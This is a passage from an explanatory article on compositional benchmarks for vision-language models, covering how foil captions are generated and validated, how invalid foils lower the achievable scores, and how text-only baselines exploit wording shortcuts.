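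The order tests need no graph. They apply the four shuffles to human captions from COCO and Flickr30k, after a program has tagged each word's part of speech:

| Shuffle | Possible result for the dog caption |
|---|---|
| Nouns and adjectives only | a white sofa on a brown cat next to a red dog |
| Everything except nouns and adjectives | a brown dog next to red sofa a on a white cat |
| Blocks of three words | sofa next to a white cat a brown dog on a red |
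| Words inside each block of three | dog a brown red on a next sofa to cat a white |

Since the shuffles are random, Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated the test with five different sets of them and reported the mean.

### VL-CheckList: one word replaced

*VL-CheckList* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) sorts its foils by the kind of atom that changes, to diagnose what a model can and cannot recognise. All are replace foils. For the caption "A black bear is holding a stick", a foil could make the bear red, turn the stick into an apple, or change "holding" to "throwing". Attributes divide further into colour, material, size, state and action, and relations into spatial ones ("on" becomes "under") and actions ("catch" becomes "eat").

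Zhao and colleagues take only part of their material from scene graphs. Besides Visual Genome, they use three other labelled datasets: VAW, which covers attributes; SWiG, which records the role of each participant in an event; and HAKE, which links people's body parts to what they are doing. With SWiG, for instance, they replace one participant in the event with something that does not fit the image.

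For Visual Genome, a program uses word vectors to assign each atom to the closest category. It then draws a random replacement, using a similarity threshold of 0.5. An attribute's replacement must come from the same class, so a colour replaces a colour. Zhao and colleagues do not specify whether a replacement has to be above or below the threshold. Words above it would make harder foils but could include near-synonyms, which would make some foils true. Words below it would make foils that are easier but less likely to be true by accident. The researchers corrected some unsuitable pairs by hand.

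The object foils also have labels for the object's size and position, so that researchers can see whether a model misses small objects or those near the edge. An object is small if its box has at most 1,024 pixels and large if it has more than 9,216. It is central if the distance between its centre and the image's centre is at most a third of half the diagonal. The cat's box has 18,200 pixels, and its centre is about 103 pixels from the middle of the photograph, whose half-diagonal is 500 pixels. VL-CheckList would therefore label the cat large and central, whereas ARO drops it for being too small.

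According to *Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs* (2023), each image has a true caption and a foil that differ by one word, so most of the object and attribute items test recognition rather than binding.

### Hard Negative Captions: foils from the same picture

Dönmez and colleagues published the Hard Negative Captions dataset in December 2023 at the CoNLL conference in Singapore. A preprint of the paper went online in May 2026, so the dataset can look newer than it is. Most of it is training data, with a small hand-written test set.

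The program uses GQA's scene graphs to fill in templates for 12 types of caption. For the dog photograph, the templates could produce the pairs below. GQA's graphs contain many left and right relations, so the examples assume that the graph also places the dog to the left of the cat.

| Caption type | True caption | Foil |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | The dog is brown. | The dog is white. |
| Attribute in a relation | The brown dog is on the sofa. | The white dog is on the sofa. |
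| Relation | The dog is on the sofa. | The dog is to the right of the sofa. |
| Relation with attributes | The brown dog is to the left of the white cat. | The brown dog is to the right of the white cat. |
| Count | There is one dog. | There are two dogs. |
| Comparison of counts | There are as many dogs as cats. | There are more dogs than cats. |
| Existence, by attribute | There is at least one dog that is brown. | There is no dog that is brown. |
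| Existence, by relation | There is at least one dog that is on the sofa. | There is no dog that is on the sofa. |
| "Both", by attribute | There are both a red sofa and a white cat. | There are both a red sofa and a brown cat. |
| "Both", by relation | There are both a dog on the sofa and a cat to the right of the dog. | There are both a dog on the sofa and a cat to the left of the dog. |
| "Either", by attribute | There is either a white sofa or a brown dog. | There is either a white sofa or a white dog. |
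| "Either", by relation | The dog is on either the sofa or the cat. | The dog is to the right of either the sofa or the cat. |

Dönmez and colleagues differ from CREPE mainly in where they get the wrong word. CREPE takes "bench" or "fox" from WordNet, so a model can reject the foil by detecting that the picture has no bench or fox. Dönmez and colleagues take the new object, attribute or relation from the same scene graph. "The dog is white" uses a colour that is in the picture, but on the cat. To reject this foil, the model has to identify which animal is white. Some of these replace foils therefore test binding, much as swap foils do.

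Replacing words with others from the same picture easily produces nonsense, such as "the table is sleeping", so the program accepts a new pairing only if it occurs somewhere in GQA's graphs. It also draws replacements in the same proportions as the words in the true captions. "Left" and "right" are by far the most common relations in the true captions, and an early version that chose all replacements with equal probability gave foils a recognisably different vocabulary. For the same reason, "no" and "at least one" appear equally often in true and false captions.

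Other rules deal with captions whose truth is unclear. The program skips captions that mention two objects of the same class ("the sheep to the right of the sheep"), spatial relations between two body parts, and spatial relations with something that fills much of the scene, such as grass or sky. It also uses the bounding boxes to look for spatial relations that the annotators left out. For example, a candidate foil might change "the dog is on the sofa" to "the cat is on the sofa". The graph has no such relation, but the cat's box lies inside the sofa's. If the program infers from the boxes that the cat is on the sofa, it drops the candidate. CREPE's graph-based rules would let this true caption through as a foil. The box check can also be wrong, because the boxes are flat and a cat standing in front of the sofa would look much the same.

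This produces 16.4 million training captions and 2.3 million validation captions, an average of about 240 per image. The dataset's public record (Tilli, 2024) specifies one foil for each true caption, so about half of the captions are false. For the test set, 19 student annotators wrote 3,201 captions for 100 images. They had to use GQA's vocabulary, choose wrong objects that were present in the scene, and choose wrong attributes and relations that were as plausible as the true ones.

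### The four collections compared

The table counts foils where the sources allow it, but some published totals include the true captions. For example, CREPE's short-caption sets have 309,342 to 325,523 texts, and one in eleven is true. The VL-CheckList total comes from *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 17 benchmarks. The survey's ARO total of 58,685 equals ARO's relation and attribution items plus 6,000 images for the order tests.

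| Collection | Source data | Foil types | Foils per true caption | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREPE, 4 to 12 atoms | Visual Genome graphs | replace, swap, negate | 5 of each type | 183,855 foils |
| CREPE, short captions | Visual Genome region descriptions | replace, compound | 4 replace, 6 compound | 281,220 to 295,930 foils for each training set |
| ARO, relations | GQA graphs | swap | 1 | 23,937 items |
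| ARO, attribution | GQA graphs | swap | 1 | 28,748 items |
| ARO, order | COCO and Flickr30k captions | shuffle | 4 | 6,000 images |
| VL-CheckList | Visual Genome, VAW, SWiG, HAKE | replace | 1 | 46,833 items |
| Hard Negative Captions, automatic | GQA graphs | replace, negate | 1 | 18.7 million captions, about half of them foils |
| Hard Negative Captions, hand-written | GQA images | replace, negate | 1 | 3,201 captions, true and false |

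## How do authors make sure that a foil is false?

An invalid foil is a caption meant to be false but true of the image. A model can fail the item by scoring such a foil as highly as the original caption, even though it has made no mistake. To prevent this, authors restrict which words can replace others, use a second model to compare the two captions or inspect the image, and ask people to check the foils. Each method misses some cases, so authors usually combine several.

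### How a true caption ends up as a foil

Many foils are invalid because annotators left out facts about the image, as with the furry dog whose scene graph lists only "white". Relations are a bigger problem than attributes, since ten objects form 45 pairs and annotators describe only some of them. Dönmez and colleagues found the relations in scene graphs so sparse that some of their early foils did not contradict the image. They concede that their bounding-box check does not fill the gaps in the graphs, and they suggest an object detector as a more robust solution.

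Other foils are true because of what the words mean. This happens with symmetric relations such as "next to", and also with synonyms and broader words. Replacing "sofa" with "couch" doesn't change the meaning, and replacing "dog" with "animal" only makes the caption vaguer. Changing a plural to a singular is a subtler case, because "a vase with a flower in it" is arguably still true of a vase that holds several.

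Finally, the annotations can be wrong. FOIL-COCO uses a missing COCO label as evidence that an object is absent, because COCO's labels are meant to cover every object from 80 categories. *RePOPE* (2025) corrects POPE, a benchmark that uses the same labels to test whether models report objects that are not in the picture. The errors were unevenly spread across POPE's subsets, and correcting them noticeably changed the ranking of the models.

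### Checking the words

Rules about vocabulary deal best with synonyms and broader words. In VALSE, Parcalabescu and colleagues replace a verb only with an antonym, or at least with a verb that is not a synonym, broader term or narrower term according to WordNet. Such a rule does little about facts the caption omits. For example, it would allow "furry" to replace "white", even though a white cat may also be furry. CREPE's stricter rule excludes "furry" but still allows "black" to replace "white", so the foil is true if the cat is black and white and the annotator wrote only "white".

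An entailment model reads two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Parcalabescu and colleagues illustrate the three outcomes with the caption "A mother scolds her son":

| Candidate foil | Relation to the caption | Usable? |
|---|---|---|
| A mother encourages her son. | contradicts it | yes |
| A mother camps with her son. | neither | only after checking the image |
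| A mother talks to her son. | follows from it | no |

If the caption is true of the image and the foil follows from the caption, the foil is also true. But a foil that does not follow from the caption can still be true. For example, the mother may be scolding her son on a camping trip. For plurals and spatial relations, Parcalabescu and colleagues therefore kept only foils that the model labelled as contradictions.

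They also checked samples of the model's labels by hand. The model made two errors on 30 pairs with spatial relations. On 60 pairs with plurals, its "contradicts" labels were all correct, but a third of its "follows" labels were wrong. For actions, the "contradicts" labels were again correct, but up to 97.1% of the "follows" labels were wrong. Filtering on these labels would have thrown out many good foils, so they relied on human checks alone for actions.

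### Checking the image with another model

No comparison of texts can establish that the dog is furry, because only the image contains that fact. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FINER*, use a vision-language model to look for such cases. Their benchmarks ask questions in which one object, attribute or relation is wrong. For each atom, a language model proposes four wrong alternatives. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a generative vision-language model, then sees the image with all five options and gives each a probability *pᵢ*. Xiao and colleagues compute the entropy

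*H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ*

which is near 0 when the model is sure of one option and about 1.6 when it spreads its probability evenly over all five. If the model picks a supposedly wrong option with low entropy, that option may well be in the picture, and the language model has to write a new one. In one case the original object was "wall" and an alternative was "ground". The model chose "ground" with an entropy of 0.0119, the ground was indeed visible, and the replacement was "ceiling".

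To set the cut-off, a person inspected the model's wrong answers ten at a time, in order of increasing entropy, until none of the ten alternatives was in the image. The cut-off was 0.4 or 0.8, depending on the benchmark and the kind of atom. The procedure replaced 907 alternatives in one benchmark and 8,212 in the other, about 2% of those proposed.

The checker can also be wrong with high confidence. It once chose "is behind the" for two cars when that was false, so the pipeline discarded a valid foil. Xiao and colleagues accept such losses because their priority is to remove true statements. But the discarded foils include some that a strong model wrongly judged true, so the remaining test may be a little easier for models with similar weaknesses.

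### VALSE: every item checked by people

In VALSE, Parcalabescu and colleagues count an item as valid if the foil differs minimally from the caption, does not accurately describe the image, and independent judges agree that only the caption fits. VALSE covers six linguistic phenomena, some with more than one set of items. The existence and counting items come from "how many" questions in Visual7W, a question-answering dataset. The plurals and spatial relations come from COCO captions, the actions from SWiG's event annotations, and the pronouns from VisDial, a set of dialogues about images.

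In the plural items, a foil that says "a flower" may still be true of an image with several flowers, so it has to say "exactly one flower" or "a single flower". If these phrases occurred only in foils, a model could use them to identify foils without looking at the image. Parcalabescu and colleagues therefore add explicit quantities to the true captions too, and they build foils in both directions, from singular to plural and from plural to singular.

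Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then judged each candidate. They saw the image and the two texts, with the differing words in bold, but did not see which text was the original. They could answer that only the first text fitted the image, only the second, both, or neither, or that they could not tell. A candidate passed if at least two workers answered that only the original caption fitted.

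| What changes | Caption → foil | Candidates | Passed | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | no animals → animals | 534 | 94.6% | 76.8% |
| Singular or plural | some flowers → exactly one flower | 1,000 | 85.1% | 61.7% |
| Counting, balanced | four zebras → six zebras | 1,000 | 86.8% | 59.8% |
| Counting, both numbers 0 to 3 | two → three | 1,000 | 90.0% | 63.7% |
| Counting, true number at least 4, foil at most 3 | five → two | 756 | 91.4% | 69.0% |
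| Spatial relation | on a table → underneath a table | 614 | 87.1% | 52.3% |
| Action replaced | a man shouts → smiles at a woman | 779 | 83.2% | 54.9% |
| Roles swapped | man shouts at woman → woman shouts at man | 1,042 | 91.1% | 72.6% |
| Pronoun, main set | Are they in a zoo? No → Yes | 916 | 77.3% | 54.5% |
| Pronoun, small separate set | same edit | 141 | 73.8% | 48.9% |
| Sample from FOIL-COCO | one noun replaced | 1,000 | 94.3% | 81.1% |

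Overall, 87.7% of the candidates passed, or 86.9% without the FOIL-COCO sample. The published rate of unanimous agreement is 73.6% of the items that passed, or 64.5% of all candidates.

The plural and spatial foils had already passed the entailment filter, but 14.9% and 12.9% of them still failed human validation, so the automatic check could not replace human checking. An item can also fail when the foil is false, because the original caption is wrong or the picture is unclear. The pronoun items failed most often, but their foils only switch "yes" and "no", which cannot both be right, so the problem was probably with the questions, the recorded answers or the images.

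Parcalabescu and colleagues recruited 63 workers who had chosen the original caption at least 70% of the time in a trial. This selection would favour people who read the texts as the designers did.

### CREPE: a sample checked and the failures left in

Parcalabescu and colleagues removed the items that failed, and Hsieh and colleagues also filtered SugarCrepe by hand. CREPE is too large for that, so Ma and colleagues had two annotators check a random 1% of its test queries to estimate how many foils were really false. The annotators judged 83.7% of the foils for the longer captions and 86.0% of those for the short captions to be false. For the longer captions, the appendix gives a breakdown by type. The last column below is calculated from the second and shows how often two annotators would agree if each called that share of foils false at random.

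| Foil type | Judged false | Annotators agreed | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 91.6% | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Swap | 70.1% | 58.5% | 58.1% |
| Negate | 72.4% | 59.5% | 60.0% |

Around 30% of the swap and negate foils were therefore doubtful. But the two annotators agreed no more often than they would have by chance, so 30% is only a rough estimate. The published figures are also not fully consistent, because the overall agreement of 84.3% is higher than the agreement for any single type. The revised edition of CREPE has less than half as many swap foils as the conference edition by Ma and colleagues but reports the same audit figures, so those figures may describe the older, larger set.

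One published negate foil shows how a graph-based check can fail. The true caption mentions a spatula in a deep-dish pizza, and the foil changes this to "an object that is not a spatula". Any topping makes the foil true, even if no annotator recorded it.

Some of the supposedly true captions were also wrong. In a separate 2% sample, annotators judged 87.9% of the captions GPT-3 wrote to be faithful to the image. *Auto-Comp* avoids building foils on wrong captions by validating each image-caption pair before swapping its elements.

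### How invalid foils lower the best possible score

Let *q* be the share of foils that are true of their image. Suppose that a perfect model gives all true captions the same score and all false ones a lower score, and that the evaluator breaks ties at random. With one foil per item, the model wins outright if the foil is false and wins half the time if it is true:

*expected score = (1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2*

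At *q* = 0.3 this is 85%. With *h* foils, of which *K* are true, the model has *K* + 1 equally good captions to choose from and picks the original with probability 1/(*K* + 1). If each foil is invalid independently of the others, the average is

*Σₖ C(h, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ʰ⁻ᵏ / (k + 1)*

where *C(h, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* foils out of *h*. Since *C(h, k)/(k + 1) = C(h + 1, k + 1)/(h + 1)*, the sum simplifies to

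*expected score = (1 − (1 − q)ʰ⁺¹) / ((h + 1)q)*

CREPE's longer captions come with five foils of a type, so *h* = 5, and *q* = 0.3 gives 49%. With the audit's figures, the ceilings are:

| Foil type | Share invalid, *q* | Ceiling with one foil | Ceiling with CREPE's five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 0.084 | 96% | 81% |
| Swap | 0.299 | 85% | 49% |
| Negate | 0.276 | 86% | 52% |

The result is sensitive to the assumption that foils are invalid independently of one another. Invalid foils probably cluster, since an image with a badly incomplete graph is likely to produce several. In the extreme case, where either all five foils for an image are true or none are, the ceiling at *q* = 0.3 rises to 75%. If they are instead spread as evenly as possible, with one or two per image, it falls to 42%. The calculation also assumes that the original caption is always true, which CREPE's check of the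 GPT-3 captions suggests is too generous.

The ceiling also assumes that a perfect model breaks ties at random. A real model rarely gives two captions exactly the same score, and it may score the original higher because the wording sounds more natural. It could then beat the ceiling without using the image any better than a perfect model. Under the stricter rule that a model must answer "yes" to the caption and "no" to the foil, there are no ties to break. A perfect model then fails every item with an invalid foil and scores 1 − *q*, or 70%.

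Invalid foils also make the differences between weaker models look smaller. Suppose a share *q* of the foils is invalid, and a model chooses correctly on a share *a* of the genuine foils and guesses on the invalid ones. With one foil, its score is *(1 − q)a + q/2*. At *q* = 0.3, a model with *a* = 90% scores 78% and one with *a* = 60% scores 57%, so a gap of 30 points shrinks to 21. CREPE's errors mattered less in 2022, when models scored near or below chance on its swap foils, but Ma and colleagues warned that these errors could become a problem once models improved.

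### Why human accuracy is the ceiling to compare with

Because *q* is hard to estimate, a more direct approach is to have people take the finished test. Their score reflects the combined effect of invalid foils, wrong captions and unclear pictures, so there is no need to assume that these problems are independent. Comparing a model with people is fair only if both choose from the same captions under the same rule, and the people don't know which caption is the original. If people score 85% and a model scores 80%, the relevant gap is the five points between them rather than the twenty points between the model and a perfect score.

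Ma and colleagues report that people scored 100% on CREPE's short captions, which is hard to reconcile with their own audit. The audit found 14% of foils invalid, and each caption has four replace foils, so a judge who picked at random among the captions that were true of the image would score about 76%. People could score higher by guessing which caption was the original, or the audit may have marked some valid foils as invalid.

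VALSE's validation doesn't give a reliable estimate of human accuracy either. It kept only items that a majority of annotators got right, so the majority vote is 100% accurate by design. Based on the published counts, individual annotators chose the true caption in about 91% of their judgments on those items, but this is probably also too high because the same judgments decided which items stayed. Parcalabescu and colleagues caution against treating their agreement statistics as a human ceiling, because some annotators judged far more items than others and annotators had five answers to choose from.

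New annotators who see only the finished items avoid this circularity. In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) had three people label a random 1% of their balanced test set, SCoDA, and found a human accuracy of about 94%.

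## Can the right caption be picked without seeing the image?

On many foil tests, the right caption can be picked without seeing the image, because a foil can be so odd that nobody needs the image to reject it. For example, swapping the dog and the sofa in "a brown dog on a red sofa" produces "a red sofa on a brown dog". Someone who has never seen the photograph will pick the first caption because sofas don't lie on dogs. A language model trained only on text will usually pick it too. The item is meant to test whether a model can tell which object is on which, but general knowledge is enough to pass it.

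Swapping the colours in "a brown dog and a white cat" produces a foil as plausible as the original, so plausibility alone doesn't reveal the right caption. Rule-based programs produce both plausible and implausible foils because the scene graphs they use record what is in one picture, not what is usual.

### Four cues in the wording

A text shortcut is a difference in wording, length or plausibility that gives the true caption away. To measure how much the wording reveals, researchers run a blind baseline, a program that chooses between the captions without seeing the image. Four cues account for most of what these programs pick up:

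| Cue | Foil for the dog photograph | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible content | a red sofa on a brown dog | sofas do not lie on dogs |
| Bad grammar | sofa next to a white cat a brown dog on a red | it is not a sentence |
| Length | a brown dog on a red sofa next to a white cat and a parrot | it is three words longer |
| Distance from COCO style | a brown dog on a red ottoman next to a white cat | COCO's annotators would rarely write "ottoman" |

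Published benchmarks contain cruder cases than these. Hsieh and colleagues found "A gray bathtub is looking at a white cat" in ARO, "Sheep is hardwood" in VL-CheckList and "Right has word another word" in CREPE. With Negate foils, a program can pick the right caption by choosing the one without "no" or "not".

The COCO cue is harder to notice. In many tests, COCO's annotators wrote the true captions, which are short, plain sentences about everyday scenes, while a program or a language model wrote the foils. Vo, Shoer and Penamakuri (2026), in *Whispers from the Neighbors*, came close to isolating this cue on SugarCrepe. They averaged the text vectors of the human captions of a different, randomly chosen image and picked whichever candidate caption was closer to that average. Those human captions contain no information about the picture in question, yet this method chose the true caption 63.1%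 of the time, averaged over the text encoders of six contrastive models. Resemblance to COCO captions in general probably explains most of the 13 points above chance, although length and plausibility may contribute.

### FOIL-COCO without the picture

The first clear case of a foil test that a blind program could pass was FOIL-COCO. Its designers' own text-only model had reached only 55.6%. A year later, Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018), in *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, trained a small neural network on the same task of judging single captions as correct or foiled. It received only a list of the words in the caption, without their order:

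| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Object counts from the image, no caption | 50.0% |
| Caption words only | 89.3% |
| Caption words and a general-purpose image vector | 88.4% |
| Caption words and objects found by a detector | 95.1% |
| Caption words and COCO's own object labels | 96.5% |
| Humans, majority of three | 92.9% |

A classifier given only the caption's words came within four points of human accuracy. With a count of the objects in each of COCO's 80 categories, it did better than people. The counts probably made this easy, because Shekhar and colleagues had built the foils by inserting objects that those same labels showed were absent from the image. The classifier could find a foil by checking whether any object named in the caption had a count of zero, without any understanding of composition.

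Madhyastha and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to the blind classifier's decisions. In 96.6% of cases, the word that contributed most was the one swapped in to make the foil. In "person on ball on sidewalk passing newspaper boxes", for example, it was "ball".

Shekhar and colleagues used different word pairs for training and testing, but this did not prevent the bias, because the same word could appear in both sets of pairs. The training foils use 70 different replacement words and the test foils use 71, from a vocabulary of 73, so at least 68 words serve as replacements in both. A classifier could therefore learn that "ball" suggests a foil, even if it had not seen the test pair containing that word. This is probably part of the explanation, though the same words also occur in true captions. Madhyastha and colleagues did not detect a similar bias in related datasets that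 replace verbs, adjectives, adverbs or prepositions.

The gap between 55.6% and 89.3% also shows that one text-only model's low score is poor evidence that a test has no text shortcuts. Madhyastha and colleagues trained a text-only network of the same general type as Shekhar and colleagues', and it reached 85.1%.

### A plausibility model against 17 CLIP models

In 2023, Hsieh and colleagues tested whether the benchmarks of the time had the same weakness. They used two blind models, neither of which had any training on the benchmarks. Vera is a language model that estimates how plausible a statement is. The other model rates whether a sentence is grammatical. For each item, the blind model scored every candidate caption and picked the highest. Hsieh and colleagues ran 17 CLIP models on the same ten tasks, and the last column gives the best CLIP result on each:

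| Task | Chance | Vera | Grammar model | Best of 17 CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREPE, replace | 16.7% | 43.7% | 18.2% | 27.6% |
| CREPE, swap | 16.7% | 70.8% | 50.9% | 32.7% |
| CREPE, negate | 16.7% | 66.2% | 9.8% | 31.3% |
| ARO, relations | 50% | 61.7% | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| ARO, attribution | 50% | 82.6% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| ARO, order, COCO | 20% | 59.8% | 74.3% | 44.9% |
| ARO, order, Flickr30k | 20% | 63.5% | 76.3% | 52.5% |
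| VL-CheckList, objects | 50% | 82.5% | 58.0% | 87.9% |
| VL-CheckList, attributes | 50% | 74.0% | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 50% | 85.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |

Vera alone beat every CLIP model on nine of the ten tasks, all but object replacement in VL-CheckList. The comparison favours CLIP, because the last column shows whichever CLIP model scored highest on each task. The grammar model did best on ARO's order tests, where shuffling makes the sentences ungrammatical. It fell below chance on CREPE's negate foils, so it doesn't help reject a fluent sentence that begins "there is no".

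General-purpose language models do even better on ARO. Wu and colleagues used the smallest version of GPT-2, which is about the size of a vision-language model's text encoder, and chose the caption that was most predictable under the model. This method picked the true caption in 85.1% of relation swaps and 76.6% of attribute swaps, compared with 59.8% and 61.4% for CLIP, and scored above 95% on the order tests. In *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023), Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues trained a captioning model with no image input, and it did only slightly worse on ARO than their captioners that received images.

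### The 2025 audit

Udandarao and colleagues compared a language model's ratings of true captions and foils on 12 of their 17 benchmarks. The ratings differed most on ARO, CREPE, VL-CheckList, VALSE, SugarCrepe and ColorFoil, which replaces colour words. They published full accuracy results for SugarCrepe, VALSE and VL-CheckList.

Their simplest blind baseline is LLaMA2-13B, a language model from Meta. A caption *C* consists of tokens *c₁* to *cₙ*, which are words or pieces of words. The language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the unnormalised log-likelihood adds up the logarithms:

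*L_unnorm(C) = Σᵢ log P(cᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)*

The normalised version divides by the number of tokens:

*L_norm(C) = L_unnorm(C) / n*

The baseline picks the caption with the higher value. The unnormalised version tends to favour shorter captions, as Hodosh and Hockenmaier's caption generator did. When a foil only adds words to the end of the true caption, the arithmetic decides the outcome, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero:

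*L_unnorm(foil) = L_unnorm(true) + log P(extra words | true) ≤ L_unnorm(true)*

Adding "and a parrot" to the end of the dog caption therefore lowers the unnormalised score, however likely a parrot is. The normalised score removes most of this effect and mainly measures plausibility per token, but it can be higher for the longer, false caption. Suppose that the twelve-word true caption has a sum of −36 and that "and a parrot" adds −6. The averages are then −3.0 for the true caption and −2.8 for the foil, so the foil scores higher because words such as "and a" are easy to predict.

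The second kind of baseline is a captioning model that Udandarao and colleagues trained on 1.28 billion samples from the web and then tested without images, using the normalised score. One version learned from images and captions, another from captions alone. They also fine-tuned both on COCO, and they treat the resulting gain as a measure of the COCO cue. For SugarCrepe, the table shows the version trained on images and captions, next to OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32:

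| SugarCrepe foils | CLIP | LLaMA, normalised | LLaMA, unnormalised | Blind captioner | Blind captioner, tuned on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an attribute | 68.2% | 51.6% | 93.6% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Add an object | 77.2% | 16.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Replace an attribute | 80.0% | 55.3% | 59.0% | 70.8% | 74.0% |
| Replace a relation | 69.2% | 63.6% | 67.4% | 75.6% | 81.6% |
| Replace an object | 90.9% | 43.2% | 46.3% | 58.5% | 71.6% |
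| Swap attributes | 64.0% | 71.5% | 69.5% | 77.6% | 78.4% |
| Swap objects | 61.4% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Average | 72.9% | 52.5% | 70.9% | 79.0% | 82.4% |

All four blind captioners beat CLIP, averaging 78.8% to 82.4%. Much of their lead comes from the add foils, which they reject almost every time. Without those two rows, the captioner in the table averages 71.3% before COCO tuning and 76.0% after, against 73.1% for CLIP. The comparison also uses a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32. In Hsieh and colleagues' results, the largest of 17 CLIP models averages 81.9% across the same seven foil types, about level with the best blind captioner.

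COCO tuning helped most on replaced objects, where accuracy rose by 13 points, and hardly at all on swaps. That fits the idea of a style cue, since replacing an object introduces a word the annotator did not choose, while a swap only reorders the annotator's words.

LLaMA's 16.3% on added objects is so far below chance that reversing its choices would give 83.7%. This may also explain why Vo and colleagues found that GPT-2 picked the true caption in only 44.4% of SugarCrepe items. They treat SugarCrepe as an exception because blind models can solve the other tests. Weighting LLaMA's normalised scores by the number of items of each type gives a similar 44.9%, so GPT-2's low score probably reflects the per-token rule rather than an absence of cues.

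On the other two benchmarks, the results are closer for VALSE and less close for VL-CheckList:

| Average accuracy | CLIP | LLaMA, normalised | LLaMA, unnormalised | Four blind captioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALSE | 64.0% | 65.4% | 63.8% | 60.3–62.8% |
| VL-CheckList | 71.6% | 58.3% | 71.1% | 78.2–79.2% |

Only one of the six baselines beats CLIP on average across VALSE, and its 1.4-point lead is better described as a draw. The gaps are much larger on some types of foil. The best blind baseline scored 88.6% on swapped roles, such as who shouts at whom, against 68.6% for CLIP, and 83.1% on spatial relations, against 64.3%. On the noun foils that VALSE takes from FOIL-COCO, a COCO-tuned captioner reached 90.9% and CLIP 88.8%. People had checked those foils and removed the invalid ones, but checking that a foil is false does not make it harder to spot without the image.

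CLIP still beats the blind baselines where the foil is as plausible as the true caption and recognising what is in the picture is enough to choose between them. It scored 90.9% on SugarCrepe's object replacements, where no blind baseline got above 71.6%. It also led on replaced attributes in SugarCrepe, on objects in VL-CheckList, and on existence, replaced actions and two of the three counting sets in VALSE. Apart from the add foils, the blind baselines had their largest leads over CLIP on swaps and relations, where a model has to represent more than which objects are present.

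### Reading a score next to a blind baseline

If a program can score 80% on a test without the image, a vision-language model's score of 80% is little evidence of compositional understanding. The model may still have reached its answers differently from the program. Whether it did depends on how its answers vary with the cue the program uses, which Wu and colleagues examined on ARO's attribute swaps. They averaged the predictions of three language models and separated out the roughly 15% of items on which this average preferred the foil. A model that follows plausibility will choose wrongly on these hard items.

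| Model | All items | Hard items | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.4% | 57.9% | 3.4 |
| NegCLIP, trained with swapped captions | 74.9% | 61.7% | 13.2 |
| BLIP, image-text matching score | 88.6% | 88.1% | 0.5 |

NegCLIP's accuracy depends heavily on caption plausibility, while CLIP's hardly does. BLIP scores highest and its accuracy barely varies with plausibility, so its success on these swaps can't come from picking the more plausible caption. A blind baseline would have cast equal doubt on NegCLIP's and BLIP's high scores. But this measure covers only the cue that these language models detect, and a model could still use another one.

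CLIP's results on the order tests support the same conclusion. GPT-2 solves these tests almost perfectly from the text, so a contrastive model whose score tracked grammar would do well on them too. Yet the six contrastive models that Vo and colleagues tested averaged 31.1% on the COCO version and 38.1% on the Flickr30k version, so their scores made little use of grammar.

For the same reason, shortcuts do not explain a low score when the true caption is the more plausible one. A preference for plausible text can only help in that case, so a model that still fails has failed an easier test than the designers intended. When the foil reads better than the true caption, as with LLaMA's normalised score on added objects, the same preference can lower the score.

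Vision-language models also score low on tests whose captions contain no detectable cue to the right answer. In *Auto-Comp*, a language model without the image chose the right caption in 51.2% of two-object swaps, about chance. Twenty contrastive models scored between 55% and 76% on the colour swaps, while people scored about 95% or higher. Gandhi and colleagues balanced their scene-graph captions until three text-only models scored 48–50%. CLIP ViT-B/32 scored only 69.5% on their short captions, which each test a single object, attribute or relation.

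A blind (text-only) model that scores at chance doesn't rule out cues in the caption text, because a different blind model may find a cue that the first one missed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Distributional Discrepancies in Captions Improves Image-Text Alignment*, trained a text-only classifier that learned to tell true captions from foils even though the foils were coherent and logical. Among the swap foils, for instance, it could pick out captions in which colourful animals interact with a black object, a pattern that a person reading captions one at a time would be unlikely to notice.

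## How can text shortcuts be removed?

Text shortcuts arise because true captions and foils come from different sources. A person writes one and a program or language model writes the other, so a blind model can tell them apart from the text alone. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking both captions from a single source and scoring several images and captions together. Many benchmark authors have instead tried the easier approach of writing more natural foils and then discarding items until known blind models fail.

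### Better foils, then a filter

To build SugarCrepe in 2023, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write foils for COCO captions, with instructions to avoid nonsense and bad grammar. For a replace foil, ChatGPT lists the nouns, adjectives or relations in the caption, picks one, proposes a substitute, and writes the new sentence. It proposes the substitute at a high temperature, which makes its output more varied, and does the other steps at temperature zero. For a swap foil, the researchers use a single prompt to ask ChatGPT whether two parts of the caption can trade places and still describe a sensible, different scene. If not, the caption gets no swap foil.

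One COCO caption is "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant". Rules like CREPE's turn it into "A fence standing behind a woman looking at an elephant", which anyone can reject without seeing the image. ChatGPT's version is "An elephant standing behind a fence looking at a woman". Human judges found ChatGPT's swap foils more sensible than rule-based ones in 68% of cases and equally sensible in 28%.

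Hsieh and colleagues left out shuffle and negate foils because their wording reveals that they are foils. The final set has 7,512 items: 3,846 replace foils, 2,754 add foils and 912 swap foils. Swap foils, which test binding most directly, make up only 12% of the items. Another 37% are add foils, whose extra length also helps identify them.

Hsieh and colleagues then compared the foils with their images by hand and removed the invalid ones, such as a foil that changes "child" to "girl" when the child is a girl.

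### Adversarial refinement on a small grid

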